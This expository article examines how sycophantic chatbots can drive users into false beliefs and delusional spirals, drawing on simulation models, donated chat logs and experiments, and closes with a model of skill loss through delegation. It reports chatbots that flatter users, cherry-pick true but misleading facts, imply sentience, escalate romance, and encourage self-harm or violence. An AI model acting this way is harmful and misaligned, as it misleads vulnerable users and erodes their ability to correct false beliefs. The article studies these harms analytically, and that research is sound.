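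The tipping point, where false claims become more likely than true ones, is a confidence of 0.4 + 0.1/π, where π is the share of replies that flatter. It is 52.5% for the chatbot in the table, 60% for one that flatters in half of its replies and 90% for one that flatters in a fifth. If a chatbot flatters in less than a sixth of its replies, the tipping point is above 100%, so the evidence favours the truth on average however wrong she is.

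### Results of the simulations

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of sycophancy, from 0 to 100%. Even with an impartial chatbot, a few users spiralled to 99% confidence in the false belief because the true facts they were shown happened to point towards it. At 10% sycophancy, where the chatbot flatters in a tenth of its replies, spirals were already significantly more common, though still rare. Under the model's rules, the chance of a spiral in a conversation with no time limit would be about 0.8% with an impartial chatbot and 3.3% at 10% sycophancy, and stopping after 100 rounds lowers both. Since 10% is below 1/6, these users still see evidence that favours the truth on average. They spiral only after a run of misleading evidence, which occasional flattery can prolong.

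At 100% sycophancy, half of the users ended up certain that vaccines are dangerous and half that they are safe. The chatbot's claims no longer depended on the facts about vaccines, so the outcome depended only on what the user said. Chandra and colleagues attribute the even split to the opinion each user happened to state first. That is a little too simple, because a user who is 60% sure of one view will still voice the other four times in ten. Under the model's rules, users end up certain of the opinion they stated first in about 74% of conversations. Once one side is three claims ahead, they end up certain of that side in about 97%.

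A fully sycophantic chatbot also invents many claims, so the false claims alone might explain the harm. To test this, Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that invents claims at random, whatever the user has said. It also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every level above zero. Under the model's rules, if all the claims are random, the spiral rate is about 23% within 100 rounds, less than half the rate for flattery. A belief moved by random claims can drift back, but flattery adds positive feedback, so each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely.

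### A chatbot that reports only true facts

An obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from inventing things. Chandra and colleagues tested a factual sycophant, which must report one of two facts truthfully but picks the one that better supports the user's view. It resembles a chatbot that looks up and cites its sources but has still learned to please users.

This restriction helps because the flattering chatbot sometimes has no fact that supports the user's belief. If she voices the false belief, both facts point towards the truth 36% of the time (0.6²), and the chatbot has to contradict her. The other 64% of the time, it has at least one true but misleading fact to give her. If she voices the true belief, it gives her a misleading fact only when both facts are misleading, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²). For a user who is evenly divided between the two beliefs, the chance of getting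 a misleading fact averages 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot.

The two chatbots differ once she starts to favor one belief. With a fully sycophantic factual chatbot, the evidence starts to favor the false belief when her confidence in it passes 71%, which takes a surplus of three misleading facts. With a chatbot that invents claims, a surplus of one is enough. Under the model's rules, at most about 15% of users would spiral with the factual chatbot, compared with half when it can invent claims. But in the simulations, spirals with the factual chatbot still became more common as sycophancy rose, and the increase was significant even at 10% sycophancy. A fact-checker reviewing such a conversation would find that every statement was true, but that the selection was one-sided.

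### A user who expects flattery

Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its claims but not how often this one flatters. She first treats every rate of flattery from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then revises her estimate along with her belief about vaccines.

In her first exchange with the inventing chatbot, she discounts its support because she expects it to flatter her about half of the time. When she voices the false belief, she expects an 80% chance of hearing support if the belief is true and a 70% chance if it is false. Support therefore multiplies her odds that the belief is true by only 1.14 (0.8/0.7) instead of 1.5. An objection still counts in full, because the chatbot would not object if it were flattering her. If she kept expecting flattery half of the time, she would need 35 supporting claims in a row to become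 99% confident in the belief. But a long run of support usually raises her estimate of the flattery, so later claims count for even less.

The informed user spiralled much less often than the unsuspecting one at every level of sycophancy. With the inventing chatbot, her rate was still significantly above the impartial baseline when it flattered in 10% to 50% of its replies, but declined from 60% upwards. A chatbot that always flatters agrees with whatever she has just said, so she learns to ignore it and stays undecided. One that flatters only some of the time is harder to detect. Its occasional honest objections lead her to trust it somewhat, so she gives its flattery some weight too. When the chatbot supports a false belief, it could be flattering her or she could be right, and she can't tell for certain which from the conversation alone.

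With the two remedies combined, the informed user still did better than the unsuspecting one. Surprisingly, though, the factual sycophant misled the informed user more often than the inventing one did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions. The factual chatbot contradicts her when it has no fact that supports her view, which makes it look more honest than it is.

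Chandra and colleagues compare this with Bayesian persuasion, a result from economics. A prosecutor can raise the conviction rate by choosing what evidence to gather, even if the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor chooses. But someone who starts from even odds and correctly understands how her evidence arises will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99. For the informed user, this limit applies to the average over all the levels of sycophancy she considered possible, so a particular chatbot can exceed it. The unsuspecting user has no such protection because she misunderstands where her evidence comes from. Chandra and colleagues argue that small increases still matter at scale, since a tenth of a percent of a billion users is a million people.

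Few real users could do the informed user's calculations, and some do not want to. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some people who noticed flattery stopped using AI for emotional matters, while one wrote that people begin to accept the flattery out of loneliness. A warning can help those who accept it only if they also want an accurate answer.

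### When a doubt sustains itself

Chandra and colleagues count how often beliefs go wrong in a conversation of fixed length. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, ask instead where a belief will settle if the conversation continues. They describe the user's conviction by a number H, the natural logarithm of the odds she gives the delusional view. H is 0 when she is undecided, positive when she leans towards delusion and negative when she leans towards the objective view. If she has no prior tendency towards either, her conviction changes at the rate

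dH/dt = a · H − 2r · sinh(H)

The first term is the chatbot's feedback. Its gain, a, is the strength of the chatbot's echo multiplied by the strength of the user's response to flattery, so it is zero if either strength is zero. The second term is the user's return to doubt, at a rate set by r. For small H, sinh(H) is close to H, so a slight leaning grows if a is greater than 2r and fades if it is smaller. For large H, sinh(H) grows exponentially and eventually outweighs the feedback, so the user's conviction stops rising before it reaches certainty.

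With r = 0.5, the threshold is a gain of 1. At a gain of 0.8, the user returns to indecision from any starting point. At a gain of 2, indecision is unstable. A user who starts at 51% for the delusional view ends up about 90% sure of it, because the two terms balance there (H is about 2.18). A user who starts at 49% ends up about 90% sure of the opposite.

| Gain (r = 0.5) | Confidence at which a leaning settles |
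|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 74% |
| 1.5 | 84% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 94% |

Chandra and colleagues require a settled confidence of 99% for a catastrophic spiral, which would take a gain of almost 11. By their definition, the user at a gain of 2 never spirals, even though the conversation will sustain her false belief indefinitely.

A user with a prior tendency moves towards one view faster than the other. If the rate is 0.6 towards the delusional view and 0.4 towards the objective one, the user settles at 60% confidence in the delusion without any chatbot. Feedback from the chatbot strengthens this leaning. If the feedback is strong enough, the objective view can also become stable, so two people with the same tendencies may end up with opposite views.

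Ghosh and colleagues add cited sources to the model as a push of k · μ towards the objective view, where μ is the sources' average authenticity and k is how much weight the user gives them. At r = 0.5 and a gain of 2, a push of 0.5 lowers a deluded user's confidence only from 90% to 87%, and the confidence recovers when the push stops. A steady push of more than about 0.9 removes the delusional resting point, so the user moves to the objective side and stays there even after the push ends. Random variation in the sources can also move a user to the objective side under a weaker push. The model offers an explanation of why mild counter-evidence may seem to do nothing while stronger evidence changes a person's mind for good.

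For a factual sycophant, which picks sources to suit the user, Ghosh and colleagues make μ proportional to −H. The push then reverses and becomes part of the feedback, raising the gain from a to a + k · b, where b measures how selectively the chatbot picks sources. With a = 0.8, k = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the gain is 1.1, just above the threshold of 1. If the chatbot had cited nothing, the gain would have stayed at 0.8 and the user would have returned to doubt, so the problem gets worse the more she trusts citations.

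The two models seem to give conflicting results about both remedies, mostly because they are set up differently. Chandra and colleagues found factual sycophants less dangerous than inventing ones for an unsuspecting user, whereas Ghosh and colleagues consider factual ones the harder problem. In one of their comparisons, Ghosh and colleagues give the "hallucinating" chatbot a fixed μ of 1, which means that its sources push towards the truth on average. Chandra and colleagues' inventing chatbot has no such tendency. Ghosh and colleagues also represent an informed user by setting her response to flattery to almost zero, which removes the feedback by assumption. Chandra and colleagues made their informed user work out how much to discount the chatbot's responses, and she sometimes got it wrong. Chandra and colleagues' result is the better guide to what a warning might do, because it doesn't assume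 that the warning works.

A third model comes from Gallacher's *When Conformity Becomes Structural* (2026), which, judging by its subtitle, is about AI agents and overconfidence in their principals, the people they act for. Ghosh and colleagues describe it as an extension of Chandra and colleagues' work that represents sycophancy with a coupled feedback loop. They object that both earlier models rely on heuristic arguments and case studies to explain how a user passes from one state to another. This objection is unfair to Chandra and colleagues, whose simulations follow explicit rules for every step, though they derive no threshold like a = 2r. Such a threshold is the main advantage of Ghosh and colleagues' equation over the other two models, but nobody has yet measured a or r.

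### Which results depend on the assumptions

Real questions rarely have just two possible answers. Batista and Griffiths analysed a user with any number of hypotheses, who tells the chatbot one of them and receives examples typical of that hypothesis instead of examples drawn from the world. On average over many users, beliefs move no closer to the truth, but each user becomes more confident in some hypothesis. So the main result of Chandra and colleagues, that users gain confidence without gaining knowledge, does not depend on a yes-or-no question or on false statements, since the examples may all be genuine. Batista and Griffiths tested their analysis on 557 people who tried to discover a rule about numbers. Of those who saw random examples of the true rule, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those who worked with an unmodified GPT-5.1.

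The predicted number of victims is much less robust. Suppose a user is initially 23% sure that vaccines are dangerous and the chatbot always flatters. Under the rules of Chandra and colleagues, only about 3% of such users end up convinced of the danger, because most of them mention safety first and the chatbot agrees. If the chatbot instead gives typical examples of the user's hypothesis, as in the analysis of Batista and Griffiths, the figure is 23%, equal to the initial belief. If the user always brings up the worry, however weak it is, she is always more than 99% sure of the danger after 15 replies, so her initial doubt about it doesn't protect her. This last case may be the most realistic for someone who turns to a chatbot because something is troubling her.

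Users in the simulations hear about vaccines only from the chatbot. Suppose a user also comes across n independent facts in every round, each as informative as one of the chatbot's honest facts. Even if she is already convinced of the false belief, her odds will move back towards the truth on average as long as n is greater than 6π − 1, where π is the share of rounds in which the chatbot flatters her. She needs more than two facts per round if the chatbot flatters her half of the time, and more than five if it always does. A chatbot can produce dozens of claims in an evening, so few people would meet this condition by chance, although a single decisive fact could count as much as many weak ones. The calculation also assumes that a convinced user gives outside facts as much weight as before. In the lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues, she gives them less and less weight, which would make the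 condition harder to meet with every round.

Both models also keep the chatbot's sycophancy constant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that it can change with the information the chatbot has about the user. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Earlier conversation that revealed a personality also raised the rate, even when the personality was a different person's. If π rises as a chatbot gains information about a user, an informed user who judged it fairly honest in the first week will trust it too much in the tenth. The 1% limit would no longer protect her, because she would be wrong about how her evidence arises.

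None of the numbers come from observing how people change their minds. Chandra and colleagues chose theirs to be plausible and report that the pattern of results does not depend strongly on them. They use SycEval to roughly estimate π at 50% to 70% for leading models. But SycEval measures how often a model changes its answer after an objection, while π is how often a chatbot selects evidence to please someone, which might be higher or lower. They also describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. This is doubtful for the unsuspecting user, who takes every claim at face value, because a stubborn person who ignores most of what a chatbot tells her is safer even though she reasons less well.

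*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) comes closer to real behaviour by fitting a model to conversations in which users expressed delusions. The model fitted the messages significantly better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user as well as the user's influence on the chatbot. This supports the feedback loop that all these models share. It does not test the tipping points, which concern how sure a person privately is, because people do not always type what they believe.

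## What chat logs and experiments show about false beliefs

*The Dynamics of Delusion*, by Ashish Mehta and colleagues, fits its model to the chat logs of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them, or whose families said so. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) describe how they collected these logs. Some people uploaded theirs in response to a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others donated theirs through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Journalists had already investigated some of the cases.

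The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, it is mostly GPT-4o. Nine of the 19 logs include pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine include discussions of AI sentience. Several began with ordinary tasks. One person asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another relied on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, came to believe in a method for seeing the future, and decided to notify space agencies. A third fell in love with the chatbot, came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, and died by suicide while messaging it.

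Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the collection can show what happens in a delusional spiral but not how often one occurs. The collection is also skewed toward a few heavy users, with one participant accounting for 31% of the messages and two for 48%. The shortest log has only 125 messages.

### What the percentages count

The researchers defined 28 types of message and had an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, score every message from 0 to 10 for each type that applied to its sender. They also gave the model the three preceding messages. A message was labeled as a type if its score for that type was at least 7, or at least 9 for some types.

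In the paper, more than 45% of the messages had at least one of eight labels. Press accounts have reported this as nearly half of the messages containing delusional ideas, but some of the labels cover things much milder than a delusion. A chatbot message gets one for implying that the chatbot can do something it cannot, and a user message gets one for treating the chatbot as a being with rights.

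*The Dynamics of Delusion* counts a message as delusional only if it is labeled as endorsing a delusion, meaning that the user or chatbot appears to believe something impossible or highly implausible. Jokes, metaphors and fiction do not count. By this standard, users endorsed delusions in 27,677 of their messages (15.3%) and chatbots in 59,822 of theirs (28.6%), together 22% of all messages. Moore and colleagues report identical counts for these two labels, so the difference between the papers comes from what they count as delusional.

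The labels are uncertain. In a test on 560 messages, Gemini agreed with the majority of three human raters 78% of the time. It applied 116 labels that the majority rejected and missed eight that the majority would have given. The raters also often disagreed with one another. Each label was tested on just 20 messages. Gemini marked 12 user messages and 12 chatbot messages as endorsing a delusion, and the majority agreed on eight and nine of them, respectively. The true rates could therefore differ noticeably from 15% and 29%.

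### What users and chatbots wrote

Chatbots affirmed or encouraged the user in about 65% of their messages. Gemini also labeled about 37% of the messages as attributing grand or cosmic significance to the user or the conversation, but human raters accepted only four of the 13 such labels in the test.

Users and chatbots also expressed attachment to each other. Fifteen of the 19 users expressed romantic interest at least five times. After such a message, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also continued more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages at the same relative point. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may promote excessive use or result from it. The messages may not themselves prolong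 conversations, because a user who is already in love is likely both to send them and to keep talking.

Chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. Two researchers checked every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts and confirmed 69 suicidal messages and 82 violent ones. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The paper reports that they encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases in one place and 17% in another. The 17% may be an error, because it is also the rate at which chatbots discouraged violence. The one-third figure is uncertain too, because human raters accepted only three of the ten replies that Gemini had labelled as facilitating violence. Only two participants wrote five or more violent messages, so these rates are weak evidence about chatbot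 users in general.

### Four paths of influence

The model in *The Dynamics of Delusion* predicts whether a message will endorse a delusion from the delusional messages before it in the same conversation. Influence can pass from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from either one to its own later messages. On each path, the influence at turn t is

z(t) = e^(−λ) · (z(t−1) + u(t))

where u(t) is the number of new delusional messages since the previous turn and λ is the speed at which influence fades. The model multiplies z by the strength of the path, β, and adds the result to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that the message endorses a delusion. Closely spaced messages can therefore build up a large influence even if each has a small effect.

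| Path | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Effect of one delusional message on the odds at the next turn | Average influence over all messages (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | 1.09 |

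The strengths and half-lives imply that a user's delusional message has the largest immediate effect, but this effect fades quickly. After about two more turns, a chatbot's message influences the user more than a user's message influences the chatbot.

The chatbot's influence on its own later messages was the largest overall. It averaged 1.09 log-odds, equivalent to about tripling the odds of a delusional reply. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, it raised the odds by a factor of at least 7.4. The influence was so large partly because it lasted longer and partly because chatbots endorsed delusions almost twice as often as users did. A plausible mechanism is that a chatbot writes each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If that explains the influence, a chatbot that stopped flattering its user's latest message could still continue a delusion it had helped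 to write an hour earlier.

Whether such a loop sustains itself depends on the pair. In an average pair with no delusional messages so far, the user's next message has an estimated 5% chance of endorsing a delusion, and the chatbot's has a 7% chance. After a long run of messages that all endorse one, the chances are about 72% and 95%. A rough calculation that ignores random variation suggests that such a run would gradually die out in an average pair. But if the chatbot's earlier messages influence its later ones one standard deviation more strongly than average, the chatbot can keep endorsing the delusion in more than nine replies out of ten, while the user does so in about one message in six.

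Mehta and colleagues found evidence that influence runs both ways by comparing their two-way model with one that had no path from chatbot to user. The two-way model fit better (likelihood-ratio statistic = 2,988, three degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). The statistic is large mostly because of the amount of data, since even a weak influence would be highly significant in some 390,000 messages. The multiplier of 1.7 in the table is a better guide to the size of the effect.

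### Why prediction does not prove influence

This test uses Granger causality. The chatbot is said to "Granger-cause" what the user writes if its past messages help to predict the user's next one, even when the model already includes the user's own past messages. But a third factor can produce the same pattern without the chatbot influencing the user. Suppose a woman who has hardly slept for three days asks a chatbot whether the number plates in her street contain a message for her. Her question does not endorse a delusion, so it gets no label. The chatbot tells her that they do, which gets a label, and she replies that she knew it. In the model, this counts as influence by the chatbot, although she may have been convinced before she asked.

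Errors in the labels make this problem worse. A chatbot responds to everything the user writes, so its reply may reflect a state of mind that the label on her message missed. The reply then helps to predict her next message even if it has no effect on her. The evidence that the chatbot influences itself has a similar weakness. If a user asks it to play a prophet, it may produce prophecies for fifty turns because of that request, regardless of what the first prophecy said.

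Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is weaker than experimental evidence. They consider an experiment unethical because it would mean trying to induce long delusional episodes. They also did not model what happens after a chatbot refuses to go along with a delusion or corrects it.

Simulated users avoid the ethical problem. In *Technological folie à deux*, named after a delusion that two people share and reinforce, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) ran 300 ten-turn conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini. One copy played the user, a worker who suspects that colleagues deliberately left them out of a lunch, and the other played the chatbot. The researchers varied how paranoid the user was at the start and gave the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message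 from 1 to 10. Each additional point in the chatbot's rating predicted an increase of 0.37 points in the rating of the user's next message, and the effect in the other direction was 0.45 points.

These results show that GPT-4o-mini adapts to a user's expressed paranoia, sometimes in unhelpful ways. They cannot show that people do the same, as Dohnány and colleagues point out, because the simulated user was a language model instructed to act paranoid. The judge was also a copy of the same model, so it may have associated the same language with paranoia as the speakers did.

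### Would the delusions have arisen anyway?

*The Dynamics of Delusion* sets out a rival view, in which chatbots supply the content of delusions that would have developed in much the same way without them. Radio and television have also shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. A well-known account from 1919 described patients who believed that a machine with invisible wires was controlling them. Someone with the same illness today might believe that a chatbot has become conscious.

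This view explains why so many of the 19 people had delusions about AI, and why most users have none. It also suggests that an encouraging reply is not proof of harm, because contradicting a delusion often does not help either. To show that a chatbot made a delusion worse, a researcher would have to compare its reply with another reply it could realistically have given.

The amplification view better explains conversations that began as fiction or career advice and only later became delusional, and those in which the chatbot contributed delusional content. In one log, the chatbot invented a theory of physics that the user then developed with it. In another, it dismissed articles the user offered as counter-evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger. But Moore and colleagues had no official diagnoses or health records for the users, so they cannot rule out that an illness was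 already developing when these conversations began.

Each view may be right about a different part of the problem. Mild delusional ideas are fairly common, and whether they become a clinical matter depends on how much they preoccupy and distress a person and how firmly the person believes them. A chatbot might have little effect on whether a suspicion first arises but a large effect on how many hours a person spends on it. The logs fit this possibility, since the chatbots' influence lasted longer than the users'. Researchers could help distinguish between the two views by comparing new cases of psychosis among heavy chatbot users and similar people who don't use chatbots, as long as they knew whether the heavy use or the symptoms came first.

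Experiments provide evidence that chatbots can cause false confidence about harmless matters, for example in Batista and Griffiths' test with number rules. It is therefore hard to dispute that chatbots can mislead people, but it is still an open question whether they can produce or worsen a clinical delusion, and in how many people.

### Evidence from ordinary users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied everyday disputes instead of delusions. They gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged every poster to be at fault, but in 51% of cases, on average, the models said the poster was not at fault. The Decoder describes one case where someone hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top reply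 on Reddit said visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Two experiments tested how such replies affect people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read either an agreeable reply or one that took the forum's side. On a seven-point scale, those who read the agreeable reply rated themselves 2.04 points higher on being in the right and 1.45 points lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The agreeable chatbot raised their sense of being right by 1.04 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 0.49.

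The participants also rated the agreeable replies as better, trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. In a feedback loop, this willingness to return matters more than the size of one effect, because each return repeats the loop. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a later version in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. It reports that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and that a single conversation reduced participants' willingness to take responsibility.

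Because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, the experiments can show that the chatbots caused these differences, which the chat logs cannot. The effects also changed little when the researchers allowed for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so they were not confined to a few vulnerable people. But nobody checked who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so the live experiment shows greater conviction, not necessarily false belief. Every participant in it discussed their conflict with one of two chatbots, so the results cannot show how much of the difference came from one chatbot's flattery and how much from the other's criticism. Participants rated their intentions immediately afterwards, and some may still have apologised later.

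Estimates of how many people have such problems use different denominators. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 490,000 people, based on the 700 million weekly users that Dohnány and colleagues cite. Moore and colleagues report that Anthropic classified 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude as "affective", meaning that the user wanted emotional support, advice or company. They also cite a survey in which 24% of American adults said they had used chatbots for mental health.

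| Figure | Share of what | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| More than 45% | All messages in the 19 donated logs | Any of eight labels for delusional content |
| 15.3% | Users' messages in the same logs | Apparent belief in a delusion |
| 0.07% | People who use ChatGPT in a given week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| 2.9% | Conversations with Claude | Emotional support, advice or companionship |
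| 24% | American adults in a survey | Use of chatbots for mental health |

None of these figures measures the share of users whom a chatbot has made delusional. People with psychosis use chatbots too, so OpenAI's estimate would be above zero even if ChatGPT had never worsened anyone's condition. The estimate could also miss people whose delusions sound like physics or business plans. Most of the conversations behind Anthropic's figure may have been harmless or even helpful. Moore and colleagues also mention a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have been harmful. The review confirms that clinicians see such cases, but it may have missed some because doctors don't always ask about chatbots, and a mention in the notes doesn't establish that the chatbot caused the harm.

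### Whether closer coupling raises the risk

*The Dynamics of Delusion* models all influence as starting from zero in each conversation. Real coupling often lasts longer, because many chatbots keep notes about their users or can draw on earlier conversations. Some of the people Moore and colleagues studied developed rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one conversation to the next, and one of them pasted the same mystical prompt into many conversations.

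Several experiments have varied how much information a model has about its user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks. Each student asked 90 questions on average, which produced about 34,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of conversation. The researchers then gave five models disputes from the same Reddit forum and checked whether the replies attributed any fault to the poster. Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversation history, with a profile of the student based on that history, and with artificial conversations.

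Profiles had the largest effect on three of the models, raising agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable with the full history but did not change significantly with the profile, and GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either. Artificial conversations alone raised agreement by 15% in Llama 4 Scout and 9% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a long context can make some models more agreeable even if it contains nothing about the user. Moore and colleagues cite similar evidence that models' answers to a moral dilemma changed substantially after ten rounds of discussion.

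Jain and colleagues also tested whether two of the models slanted explanations of political topics towards the students' views. The models did so only when they could infer those views. GPT 4.1 Mini described the views reasonably accurately for 71% of the students, and Claude did so for 45%. In these cases, the students rated the explanations 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to their own views on a four-point scale. Students may welcome this personalisation, but it also removes disagreement they would otherwise have met.

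*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) compared memory with plain conversation history more directly. The team, at the AI company Writer, took 598 questions about science, medicine and morals and generated a short conversation for each in which a user expresses a plausible mistake. They then put the questions to five models with no earlier conversation, with the whole conversation, or with only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the user's mistaken answer.

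| What GPT-5.2 saw before the question | Switched on moral questions | Switched on science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |

Other models showed the same pattern on moral questions. With Mem0's notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched answers 40.2% of the time, compared with 1.6% when it had the whole conversation. GPT-5.2 changed far less on science and medicine, perhaps because it has firmer knowledge there. The moral questions also have only two answers, so a model that switches from the right one almost always gives the user's.

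Bensal and colleagues attribute this effect to what the notes leave out. A memory system may record a user's belief but omit the assistant's reasons for doubting it, so the next conversation starts with the mistaken belief and without the objections to it. The amount of text does not explain the effect, because Mem0's notes for the moral questions averaged only 47 tokens. How the assistant had responded to the user's mistake made a difference with some systems but not others. On the moral questions, the rate of switching fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep when the assistant had been critical instead of supportive, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0.

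Whether closer coupling makes a chatbot echo its user more often therefore depends on the model and on what carries over between conversations. Both papers measured only what models wrote, so neither shows that a person's beliefs drift further when a chatbot remembers more. The students in the study by Jain and colleagues did not read advice about their own disputes, and the users in *Recalling Too Well* were simulated. An experiment could test for this drift by combining both papers' methods with those of Cheng and colleagues. It would randomly turn memory on or off for people who discuss a real conflict with a chatbot over several weeks, and track how sure they are that they were right.

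Memory can also preserve corrections. When the simulated user was right and the model first answered wrongly, the stored notes led it to the correct answer in 72% to 87% of the moral cases and 38% to 43% of the scientific ones. When the user was wrong but then accepted the assistant's criticism, the rate of switching with Mem0 on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. But this drop depends on the user retracting the error, which a person convinced of a delusion is unlikely to do.

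## How dependence and lost skill weaken a person's power to correct

A chatbot can lead a person into a false belief in an evening. Over months, an AI can also reduce what she can do without it. When she delegates work, she gets less practice and her skill falls. She then has more reason to delegate and is less likely to spot the AI's errors. Each cycle of this positive feedback loop takes weeks or months, so the change from one day to the next is too small to notice.

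### Delegation and skill in a simple model

Suppose a bookkeeper starts to hand some of her entries to an AI. Let d be the share of entries she delegates, and let s be her skill, measured as the share of the AI's errors that she would catch. An illustrative model of the loop is

d(t) = b + k · (1 − s(t))

s(t+1) = s(t) + 0.1 · (1 − d(t) − s(t))

where t counts months. She delegates a basic share b for convenience and more as her skill falls. The number k sets how much more, up to the point where she delegates everything. Each month, her skill moves a tenth of the way towards the share of the work she still does herself.

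She begins with full skill, b is 0.2, and the AI gets one entry in ten wrong. For every 10 points of skill she loses, she delegates another 5% of her entries if k is 0.5, or another 12% if k is 1.2.

| Month | Skill (k = 0.5) | Delegated (k = 0.5) | Missed errors per 100 entries (k = 0.5) | Skill (k = 1.2) | Delegated (k = 1.2) | Missed errors per 100 entries (k = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
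| 0 | 100% | 20% | 0 | 100% | 20% | 0 |
| 12 | 82% | 29% | 0.5 | 73% | 52% | 1.4 |
| 24 | 72% | 34% | 1.0 | 39% | 93% | 5.7 |
| 36 | 66% | 37% | 1.2 | 11% | 100% | 8.9 |
| Eventually | 60% | 40% | 1.6 | 0% | 100% | 10 |

With k at 0.5, her skill settles at 60%. With k at 1.2, she delegates everything from month 26 and keeps losing skill. She always ends up delegating everything if b + k is 1 or more. Until she does, any extra loss of skill is multiplied each month by 1 + 0.1(k − 1), which is 0.95 when k is 0.5 and 1.02 when k is 1.2. With k at 1.2, she misses only 1.4 errors per 100 entries after one year, but four times as many after two, because the AI makes more of the entries and she catches a smaller share of its errors.

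These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out the errors she would make by herself, which might be more frequent than the AI's. It also assumes that she would regain skill as fast as she lost it.

*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) simulates a more elaborate version with 1,000 workers who have six skills each. A worker who does a task alone closes up to 5% of the gap to full mastery of each skill the task uses, while one who uses AI closes about 0.1%. Reliance on AI also erodes skill directly. The study compares workers who always use AI, never use it, or start with an even chance of using it.

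With the slowest of the three erosion rates tested, simulated workers who always used AI kept very little skill and performed exactly as well as the AI alone. Those who never used it kept the most skill but performed 26.5% worse than the AI. The mixed group performed 2.8% worse than the AI, and still 2.1% worse when skill did not erode at all. It could not beat the AI because the simulation replaced a worker's answer with the AI's whenever the worker used it, so skill could not improve an assisted answer. When Di Santi and Florida added a term that let skill contribute, the pair beat both the worker alone and the AI alone in 46% of 1,215 runs. This result follows from the added term, and the simulation can't show whether real pairs work that way.

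Nobody in the simulation checks the AI, so lost skill does damage only when a worker has to manage without it, whereas the bookkeeper's loss does damage while the AI is running. The simulation also shows a problem with measuring lost skill. Di Santi and Florida propose tracking how people's performance changes between periodic tests without AI. By the end of the runs, this change averaged −0.0004 for workers who always used AI and 0.0001 for those who never did, with a spread between runs of about 0.004. The measure did not separate workers who had lost nearly everything from those who had kept their skill, probably because by then the skills had stopped changing. The bookkeeper who delegates everything would also look stable after ten years, so her employer would need a test result from before she had the AI to detect her loss.

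### Failing to learn a skill

AI may keep a beginner from acquiring skill in the first place. In the bookkeeper model with k at 1.2, anyone who starts with less than a third of full skill delegates everything from the first day and never learns. With k at 0.5, even a complete beginner eventually reaches 60% of full skill.

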